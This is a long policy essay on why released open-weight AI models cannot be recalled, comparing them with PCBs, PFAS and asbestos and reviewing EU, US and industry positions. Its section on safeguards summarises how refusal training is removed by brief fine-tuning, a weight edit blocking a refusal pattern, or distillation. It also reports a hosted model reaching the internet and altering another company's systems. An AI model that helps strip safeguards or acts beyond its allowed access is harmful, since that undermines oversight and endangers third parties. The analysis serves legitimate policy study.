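On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). It focused on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

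The chairs warn that these models could become as hard to remove as the Chinese telecommunications equipment that small American phone companies once bought. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) of the news site The Record writes that, according to the chairs, removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

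The evidence that removal takes years comes mostly from equipment. In the foreword to its report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes past removals of equipment, such as Huawei's and ZTE's, as taking years and costing billions of dollars. It says only that replacing AI models "can take months of work". It adds that a model's derivatives are much harder to trace than a piece of equipment, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

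IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of what the companies told investigators:

- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
- Airbnb used customized Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and for summaries of roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The models ran on servers in the United States.
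- Anysphere had built Composer 2, its main coding model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the original.

DoorDash's estimates are the most direct evidence of how long replacement takes, and they suggest months at most for a company that knows which models it uses. The Anysphere case better supports the chairs' concern, because a business that buys a product like Anysphere's may not know which model is inside. Finding every Chinese model in the country could therefore take much longer than replacing those already identified. For this reason, the chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and their origins. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive uses in critical infrastructure.

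Even if every American company complied, this would only remove the models from certain products. The weights would stay on Hugging Face and on private computers, so the models would not have been recalled. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so no supplier could cut them off, and none would necessarily know they had copies.

The report also accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and reproduce some of their capabilities. If so, when an American company withdrew one of its hosted models, some of that model's capabilities would remain in Chinese open-weight models.

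### What the law means by recall

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets regulators order the recall of an AI system. It defines recall as any measure aimed at returning a system already available to deployers to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawal is a separate measure that prevents a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect in August 2026.

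The developer of a hosted model can easily comply with such a request by no longer serving European customers, as Anthropic stopped serving everyone in June. The provider of an open-weight model could delete its own page, ask other websites to remove mirrors and write to the businesses it knows about, but it cannot disable the model on other people's computers.

The EU AI Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disablement of an AI system, so a provider might comply by making a serious attempt that fails. The definition also refers to systems available to deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A recall may therefore not cover a hobbyist's copy at home. Finally, the definition applies to AI systems, while Article 93 concerns models, which are usually only one part of a system. A court would have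 to decide how far the definition applies to models.

These limits make the power weak against a model that is already public, although it could still remove the model from European businesses. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and concentrates on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

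California's legislature took a narrower approach in SB 1047, a bill it passed in August 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and its derivatives. Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it to limit the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

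The amendment made the shutdown duty possible to obey, but the duty no longer covered the copies that would be hardest to stop. A developer that published its weights would have had to be able to shut down its own copy, but not copies held by others. The bill addressed those copies by forbidding developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or enable critical harm.

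## Where the comparison between chemicals and model copies holds and fails

Several writers have compared AI with a harmful material that people could not get rid of. Most were worried about society's dependence on AI rather than copied weights, so the comparisons relevant to recall have to be separated from the rest.

### Asbestos, plastics and forever chemicals

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared AI with asbestos at a medical conference in 2019. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019), he warned that AI could turn up everywhere without anyone knowingly installing it, and that people might regret this "after it's already too hard to get it all out". In one of his examples of a hidden fault, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* (2020), MIT students changed a few pixels in a photograph of a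 cat, and Google's image software then identified it, with complete confidence, as guacamole. A hospital could build similar software into its equipment and forget about the weakness.

Asbestos stays in the building where it was installed. Removing it is expensive, but once a crew has cleared a building, the problem there is solved. Asbestos is therefore a better comparison for a model inside a company's products, such as the Chinese models in American software, than for weights on thousands of private disks.

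The writer Cory Doctorow also calls AI asbestos, for a different reason. In a passage quoted in *AI is the asbestos of the web*, he predicts that employers will replace workers with AI that cannot do their jobs, and that the companies running the models will then shut them off because they lose money, leaving nobody to do the work. The damage would outlast the models. This could happen only with hosted models, since a bankrupt developer cannot switch off weights that it has already published.

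Others have compared AI to plastics. In *Is AI the new plastic?* (2025), Shah warns that by the time people understand AI's effects, it may be too late to contain them. Caroline Baxter, in Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* (2026), argues that plastic is now so much a part of daily life that removing it would damage everything around it, and that AI is becoming embedded in the same way. The Center for Humane Technology drew a similar lesson from its 2025 interview with Rob Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont over PFAS, warning of AI becoming "irreversibly entangled in our society".

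Dependence makes a technology hard to give up, but that is a separate problem from being unable to recall it. For example, a country could depend heavily on a hosted model that its developer could switch off within an hour, and it could be unable to recall an open-weight model that hardly anyone uses.

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) makes the closest comparison with PFAS, and is mainly about measuring harm. It describes how American agencies in the 1970s reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In 1983 a National Research Council report, the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four stages: identify the hazard, estimate how harm changes with dose, estimate exposure, and combine the results. It also separated this scientific work from the political decision about how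 much risk to accept. The essay recommends that AI policy keep the two apart as well, because whoever chooses the default assumptions can largely decide the result.

The essay says little about recall beyond noting that asbestos is hard to clean up and suggesting that AI policy could learn from Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. It also acknowledges limits to the comparison. Restricting AI can restrict speech, which is rarely an issue with industrial chemicals. The list of chemicals is also fairly limited, whereas the number of models keeps growing and a small change can make a model less safe.

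The second contrast is weaker than it looks, because manufacturers have often replaced a restricted chemical with a closely related one. The difference is speed, since a hobbyist can adapt an image model in minutes.

The differences between chemicals and model copies are also useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, found that scholars often learned from the differences between the two, including which policies would not work for AI.

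### Spreading and copying

Monsanto could not recall its PCBs, and Meta cannot recall Llama 2. In both cases the maker lost control at release.

The amount of a chemical is limited to what factories made, and the chemical thins out as it spreads. A tonne of PFOA mixed into twice as much water is half as concentrated, whereas everyone who downloads a model gets the complete file, however many people download it.

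Animals can partly reverse this dilution by concentrating PCBs in their bodies, but they can only concentrate PCBs that were made in factories. *Environmental chemistry and ecotoxicology* cites a finding by Paul Jepson and Robin Law that PCBs in the blubber of East Greenland polar bears rose unexpectedly between 2010 and 2013, returning to their 1983 level.

A ban on production can achieve less for AI models than for PCBs. Only a limited number of factories made PCBs, so closing them capped the total amount. When a developer stops distributing a model, the number of copies can still grow, because anyone who has the file can make more.

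Copies of an existing model can come from anywhere, but the developer keeps some control over later versions. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organization can continue to use and retrain open weights after the developer stops releasing new versions. However, it can't easily rebuild the model with different data or a different design unless the developer also published the materials and methods used to make it. The organization may therefore be able to adjust the model but not substantially improve it, and better models still come mostly from developers that can afford to train them.

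### Finding copies and destroying them

Chemists can detect PCBs in a penguin without the manufacturer's help, but a model file on a private disk leaves no trace outside that disk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), once people download the weights, the developer cannot centrally monitor how they use, change or share the model.

Developers have partial methods for tracking released models, though none reveals a particular private copy. They can watermark a model's output, or add a fingerprint to the model that helps trace derivatives back to it, but both are harder to preserve when other people can alter the weights. Developers can also check public websites for derivatives, and look at how people abuse similar hosted models for hints about what they may be doing with open ones.

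Files are much easier to destroy than chemicals because they need no incinerator. In *Wasted large language models*, Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026) apply the European Union's waste rules to AI models and note that people can delete a model at no cost and without leaving any residue. They also concede that nobody can be sure a model has gone completely out of use, since a copy may be running somewhere. Chemists know roughly where the PCBs went but cannot afford to collect them, whereas nobody can find every copy of a model, even though deleting one takes seconds.

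Unlike a PFOA molecule in a river, a model can also be repaired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make users install the new version. A published fix will therefore help a business that wants secure software, but it won't stop somebody who kept the old version because of the flaw.

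### Which harms appear late

A model's harms may appear late, as those of DDT and PFAS did. The forever-chemicals essay gives the example of software that consistently ranks certain job applicants a little lower. Any single decision may look ordinary, and the harm becomes visible only when somebody compares many of them. The essay also warns that evidence gathered inside AI companies may stay private for years, as evidence about PFAS did.

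That warning applies mainly to hosted models. Outsiders can send questions to a hosted model, but they depend on its developer for information about how people use it and what internal tests found. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine it for as long as they like. Hosted models are therefore more like PFAS in how companies could conceal harm, though open-weight models are more like PFAS in how hard they are to recall.

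Researchers who have a model's file may still fail to find its harms early. Toxicologists had plenty of DDT but missed that it thinned eggshells. Some of a model's effects may likewise appear only after many people rely on it.

### Exposure, users and defences

PCBs in a killer whale's fat can harm the whale without any further human action, but a model's weights do nothing until somebody runs them and gives the model a task. People can therefore reduce the harm from copies they can't delete by controlling access to computers or prosecuting users. However, a running model that could copy itself would need less human help.

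Nobody chooses to have PFAS in their blood. The toxicologist Linda Birnbaum says in UChicago News' *How PFAS Forever Chemicals Are Harming Our Health* that they are "basically everywhere, in everything, and in all of us". Nearly everyone is exposed to persistent chemicals, but not equally. Melymuk and colleagues report that breast milk in Czechia and Slovakia contains more PCBs, on average, than breast milk in any other industrialized country. They attribute this to late restrictions, since Czechoslovakia made PCBs until 1984 and their use wasn't limited until the 1990s. Scientists can estimate a person's exposure reasonably well from diet, home and work.

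The number of people who have a model is a much poorer guide to harm. Most of them may use it to write code or summarize documents, while a few retrain it for something dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, cites analyses showing that people have modified many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable their safeguards.

People harmed by a model often have no more choice than people who drink contaminated water. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake did not agree to it, and a job applicant may not know that software ranked the applications. But in these cases somebody decided to run the model, and a law can forbid or punish that decision, while no law can change how a PCB molecule behaves.

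Defences can also make an unchanged model less harmful. If criminals use a model to find flaws in a bank's software, the model becomes less useful to them once the bank repairs those flaws. But users can also make an old model more dangerous by giving it new abilities. Husom and colleagues mention further training, access to collections of documents, and reusable instructions for particular tasks. A model may therefore become more capable than it was when its developer tested it before release, even if its original weights stay the same.

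All this makes the idea of a dose hard to apply to AI models. Radiation regulators have long assumed that any dose adds a proportional risk of cancer, so halving everyone's dose would halve the expected number of extra cancers. The number of deepfake images people make is a fairly good equivalent of dose, but the amount of use is not a good equivalent for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one capable user might do more damage than a million others.

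### What happens when 99 percent is gone

Suppose a country has 1,000 transformers, each containing a tonne of PCBs, and each owner has a 99 percent chance of handing theirs in for destruction. On average, 990 tonnes would be incinerated, and no more than the remaining ten could leak. Incineration would not remove PCBs that had already escaped, which Melymuk and colleagues put at 20 to 35 percent of all the PCBs ever made.

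If 1,000 people with copies of a model are just as likely to delete them, ten copies would also remain on average, but any one of them can replace all the others. If each person with a copy gave one to somebody else, and the new holders did the same, ten copies would become 1,280 after seven rounds. The chance of avoiding this altogether depends on how many people have the file and how reliably they delete it:

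| Independent holders | Chance that no copy survives if each deletes with 99% probability | If each deletes with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If each of 69 holders independently has a 99 percent chance of deleting the file, the odds that all of them delete it are about even. With 1,000 holders, each would need about a 99.93 percent chance of deleting it for the odds to be even.

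Whether a model can be recalled depends more on how many independent holders it has than on how many copies exist. A company may run a model on 1,000 servers and control them all with one instruction. If that instruction has a 99 percent chance of working everywhere, the recall has a 99 percent chance of succeeding. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model running on thousands of machines, but it may be impossible to recall a model leaked to a few dozen strangers.

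Deletion can still greatly reduce a model's use, much as destroying the transformers cut the source of PCBs. If 1,000 holders used the model equally and 990 deleted their copies, its use would fall by 99 percent. The people who refuse to delete a model are probably its heaviest users, so the true reduction would be smaller. If the ten who kept it had each used it 20 times as much as each of the others, its use would fall by about 83 percent.

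Whether that is enough depends on the harm. An 83 percent fall in the use of a deepfake model would probably spare many people, but if the concern is a single catastrophic attack, the ten remaining copies matter far more than the 990 deleted ones.

### How models fall out of use

PCBs and DDT slowly break down, while model weights do not decay. The disks that store the weights fail, but their owners can copy the file to new ones. People do, however, lose interest in running a model over time.

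Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured this decline among researchers. She examined more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited any of 62 language models between 2019 and 2025. She used another language model to separate papers that had used a model from those that only mentioned it. A model's use typically rose, peaked and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, those from 2022 after two, and those from 2023 after a year and a half.

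Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. Lifespans were 23 percent shorter for each later year of release, so a model released three years after another would last less than half as long. Whether the weights were open made no clear difference. Competition from newer models probably explains the decline, although the study does not test this directly.

The figures for recent models are less certain, because Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising. The calculation could include a model from 2023 only if its use had peaked early, which might exaggerate the trend. To check for this, she required a longer observation period, and the trend weakened only modestly.

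Scientists' behavior is also poor evidence of how people who misuse models will behave, because scientists usually have good reason to switch to a better model, while a criminal may prefer an old one that refuses less.

A model that has passed its peak still exists. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists the language models that biomedical researchers used and the dates when companies planned to retire the commercial ones. Open-weight models such as Llama 2, which appeared in 133 publications, have no such date. Trišović notes that researchers can run archived weights indefinitely. This helps people who want to misuse a model as much as it helps those who want to repeat an old experiment.

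Falling use of a model therefore differs from chemical decay because it can reverse. DDT that has broken down does not re-form. But if newer models became much more expensive, or governments restricted them, people could return to an old model, and it would be exactly as capable as when it was released.

### Which inferences carry over

Martin concludes from the history of PCBs and similar pollutants that governments should prevent global contamination, because they may be unable to clean it up even over several generations. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous open-weight model. Files and molecules differ, but the argument requires only that nobody can undo the release, which is true of widely downloaded weights.

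Many researchers now accept the case for regulating chemicals on persistence alone, according to Scientific American, but that case does not extend to AI models. Some chemicals last much longer than others, so regulators can use persistence to decide which deserve the most caution. But any published file can last as long as somebody keeps a copy, whether it contains a dangerous model or a chess program, so regulators can't use persistence to decide which models to worry about. They need evidence of what people could do with each one.

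Governments also cannot assume that banning a model and waiting will work even as well as it did for PCBs. Use of the banned model may fall and defences against it may improve, but neither happens at a predictable rate, like a chemical's half-life, that would let anyone calculate when the danger will have passed.

A national clean-up would also be easier to undo for models than for chemicals. After Toronto's building owners got rid of their PCB transformers, the transformers did not come back, although PCBs could still reach the city on the wind. If a country managed to delete every copy of a model within its borders, it could have thousands again the next day if one person downloaded the model from abroad.

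## What irreversibility implies for releasing model weights

Nobody can reliably recall a widely downloaded model, so a developer's last real control over it is the decision to publish. Some people conclude that developers should hold back the weights of their most capable models, at least for a time. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights after release.
2. Users can remove the safeguards built into them.
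3. Some harms appear only after release.
4. Waiting, or giving access in stages, teaches something useful.
5. The expected harm from releasing now is greater than what delay would cost.

Few people dispute that released weights cannot be recalled. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists this among the particular problems of open-weight models. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending such models and backed by more than 230 companies and organizations, accepts that a developer loses control at release. But irreversibility alone is not a reason to withhold a model, so the argument depends on the other four premises.

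### How users remove safeguards

Training a model to refuse certain requests changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights, so anyone who reverses that training gets the knowledge back.

According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples can undo current safeguards within minutes, including those designed to resist tampering. Removing safeguards doesn't always require training. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal calculations. When they edited the weights to block that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities.

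The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Its safeguards seemed harder to get around with cleverly worded requests than those of other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI adds that people who run such a model themselves can still get around them.

Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that people can remove them by fine-tuning a closed model, or by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that skilled attackers with ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time. Unlike the developer of a model whose weights have been released, the developer of a hosted model can notice the attempts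 and respond.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can always remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. UK AISI's researchers consider this one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits in which testers have full access to the weights.

The institute tested the idea with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to find candidate documents and a small language model to judge which ones to remove. They then imitated an attacker by training the filtered models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300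 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterward, and they did as well on unrelated tasks as the models trained on ordinary text.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, so the experiment could not test whether a larger model could work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. Anthropic reported a more modest result the same year, with a filter that removed about a third of a model's advantage over guessing on a test of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

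Filtering also seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text, according to Bengio and colleagues. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still have a useful coding assistant. Cyberattacks are harder to prevent this way, because a model that understands software well enough to repair a security flaw probably understands it well enough to exploit one.

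Attempts to make safeguards resist tampering have gone less well. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted a model's weights so that the attack would fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of real attacks. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then changed small details of the attacks, such as the random order of the training examples, and much of the protection disappeared. Designers can train a model only against the attacks they simulate, while an attacker who has the weights can keep trying new ones in private.

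A third method confines the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model. In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, letting articles on biology change only certain weights, which they then deleted. Restoring the biology took an attacker seven times as many training steps as it did with a common method that suppresses knowledge after training. That is encouraging, but the model had only 254 million weights, and undoing the common method takes so little compute that seven times as much may still be little.

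### Could weights be made to expire?

Chemists have sometimes solved a persistence problem by redesigning the product. In the 1950s, rivers in Europe and North America foamed because the new household detergents had branched carbon chains, which bacteria digest poorly. Chemists developed detergents that still cleaned clothes but had straight chains, which bacteria break down readily. By the mid-1960s, manufacturers in the United States and West Germany had largely switched to them.

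Filtering a model's training data is closer to leaving out an ingredient. The resulting model file lasts as long as any other, but it contains less that anyone would want to recall. That may be a better goal than a short-lived file, because a product that breaks down quickly is not safe if it leaves something worse behind, as with the refrigerants that turn into TFA.

Bacteria break down a degradable detergent whether or not the person who poured it down the drain cooperates. No comparable process acts on a file, so an expiry mechanism would work only if the file's holder left it alone. A program could check the date before it loads the weights, but the holder could delete the check or set back the computer's clock. A developer could train a model to refuse all requests after a certain date, but people could remove that refusal just as they can remove other trained refusals.

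Encryption is more promising. The developer could distribute encrypted weights that only special chips can decrypt, and only with a valid key. But users could not inspect the model or freely alter it, which is much of why they want open weights. In effect, they would have a hosted model on their own premises. The scheme would also fail if one person extracted the weights from a chip and published them, because that copy would never expire.

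### What developers learn before and after release

Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This serious harm followed the models' release, but testers who tried to misuse them beforehand could probably have predicted it. It is therefore better evidence for thorough testing than for the claim that some harms show up only in use.

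How models behave with new tools and on real networks also supports that claim. MacCarthy describes how a contractor set up a security test wrongly, which let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to outside developers. Because the model was hosted, Meta could still have changed or withdrawn it. But Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, and if it discovered a problem after that, it could not change or withdraw every copy.

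As with the chemicals, waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a mixed example. The company thought the model might help people produce fake news, so it released four versions of increasing size between February and November. It looked for misuse during that time and reported no strong evidence of any. In August, two graduate students released their own copy of the largest version, which they had trained themselves, three months before OpenAI released the original. The delay had few downsides, but people learned little from it, partly because few had much use for a model that weak.

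Six years later OpenAI learned more from a test than it had from a staged release. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible. One version learned to solve biology problems with a web browser, and another practised hacking exercises. Neither matched OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The biology version did slightly better than other open-weight models on some tests, but OpenAI concluded that it would not add much to what people could already do.

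This is the kind of full-access audit that UK AISI recommends. Testers who use a hosted model see it only as its developer configured it, whereas a thief or hobbyist with the weights can retrain it. An audit can still miss harms that emerge only when thousands of people use the model, and in this case the company that wanted to publish the model also ran the test.

Defenders of open weights reply that outsiders learn most from a model when they have its weights. The companies behind the letter argue that closed models can fail in ways that nobody outside can detect, and they are right, as the history of PFAS suggests. However, a developer can give the weights to universities or government testers under contract without giving them to everyone, so the need for outside scrutiny supports wide access before release as much as it supports release.

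Delaying a release can also be useful even if nobody learns anything new about the model. UK AISI observes that when a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders have some time to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same without safeguards. They can use that time to repair software.

### How much risk a release adds

Researchers call the extra harm that a release makes possible its marginal risk. If people can already do something dangerous with a search engine and last year's models, a new model that does it equally well adds no danger. Most participants in the debate agree that marginal risk is the right thing to count, but they disagree about what to compare the release with.

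If the only other model with the same ability is a hosted one, the ability itself is not new, but unmonitored access to it is. How much a release adds therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several estimates, and government institutes have made others:

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
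|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 test | Overall ability of one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

How far open models trail closed ones depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of test questions, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private ones are probably the better guide. By any of these measures, an ability that exists only in closed models is likely to be downloadable within a year.

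A developer that withholds a model's weights prevents harm only until another developer releases an equally capable model. Suppose that free access to some ability would do 12 units of expected harm a year, and that another developer will publish an equally capable model in four months regardless. Withholding the weights then prevents 4 units. Releasing them would still be irreversible, but most of the harm would have happened anyway. If all the leading open-weight developers waited, they would prevent much more harm than any one of them could alone.

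Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. If each new model makes an attack 10 percent more likely than the model before it, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely. A regulator who compares each new model only with the latest published one will miss this. It would be better to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI.

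Epoch AI published a good example of added risk in October 2026. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM 5.3, the successor to the model CAISI tested, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A skilled person could have done this before, but the model lowers the price and increases the number of possible attackers. Blocking further releases of model weights would not remove GLM 5.3, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce the danger by getting updates to users faster.

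### The case for openness

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, companies that had built products on them lost access to the models through no fault of their own. Nobody could have switched off GLM-5.2 for a company running it on its own machines. A government or supplier that can recall a model can also take it away from people who depend on it, and may use that power badly.

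Independence matters even when nobody misuses that power. A law firm may be unable to send its clients' files to an outside company, and a business may not want its costs to depend on one supplier's prices. The law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions analyzing sensitive data and authorized security testing as legitimate uses of open models. Most universities and governments could not train an advanced model themselves. They could rent one, but then they could not study its inner workings or freely adapt it to a language or legal system that its developer had neglected.

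Open models are also used for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies handle risk, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

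Each of them is probably right about some attacks. A repaired program is safe from the same attack everywhere, so software defenders can gain a great deal from the same models attackers use. Biology is less favourable to defenders. If somebody released a new virus, a model might help design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

The argument for openness is weakest when supporters use these benefits to justify publishing every model immediately. An open-weight model a few months behind the best one still gives its users independence, privacy and something to study. A short delay for the few models that raise serious concerns would therefore preserve most of the benefits, but a general ban would not.

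### The dispute of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. Its general ability came close to that of the best American models, but a preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed its hacking ability well below that of the newest closed models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said that Chinese developers could face sanctions, and a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

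Nvidia and Microsoft answered on 24 July with the open letter, urging Washington not to restrict open weights. They argued that open weights widen access, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider, and that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, because it sells the chips that people would use to run the models. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI income from closed models, signed over the following weekend. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models.

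Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate position saying that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would also do little to prevent misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

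Amodei rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology, and wants models tested before release to settle the question. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain rules that keep out competitors. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. Anthropic does stand to gain from strict rules, which is a good reason to have somebody else write the tests and set the thresholds, but its interest doesn't affect whether users can strip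 a model's safeguards.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, sets a more demanding test in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release. But he would let a government block one only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than shift access to another country. In July he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would.

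Both conditions are sensible, and supporters of restraint often neglect the second. But if some harms appear only after release, a government that requires clear evidence before it acts will always be too late to prevent them. The same problem arose with persistent chemicals, where the two sides mostly disagreed about who should bear the burden while the data were missing. Buytaert's standard is reasonable for harms that an audit can detect, provided that someone is required to do the audit, and he does make developers responsible for testing. Applying the standard to harms that no audit can detect means accepting the risk.

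| Who | What they accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Microsoft and Nvidia letter | Nobody can recall released weights | That the expected harm exceeds the cost of restriction |
| Anthropic | Nobody can recall the weights, and guardrails are very hard to apply to them | That anyone can know before testing whether a release does more harm than good |
| Buytaert | Nobody can recall the weights or keep their safeguards in place | That any open-weight model was dangerous enough to block by July 2026 |
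| MacCarthy | Users can remove safeguards within minutes | That this makes safety reviews pointless, or bans unenforceable |

The parties largely agree about recall and safeguards but disagree about how large the added harm is, whether delay would reduce it, and who has to prove it.

### The American review programme and the autumn proposals

President Trump signed an order in June that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House told AI companies how this would work. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models were exempt, though the government might review them later if their abilities increased sharply. MacCarthy believes that Chinese models are exempt too. This is hard to confirm because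 the government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

If only one kind of model is reviewed before release, it should be the open-weight kind, because developers can still correct or withdraw a hosted model afterwards, while nobody can withdraw released weights. The programme instead exempts open-weight models. The reason may be that closed models usually gain dangerous abilities first, so the government can learn from testing them what open models will be able to do some months later.

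MacCarthy wants the review to cover both, with a ban on models that fail. He argues that a ban would limit access even if some bad actors still downloaded the models, because most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on commercial cloud services, and American law can reach both. He compares this to gun control, which he says works even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison holds for ordinary users but is weaker for a few determined attackers, since weights can be copied and guns cannot. Cloud services may also matter less over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best models from a year or less earlier.

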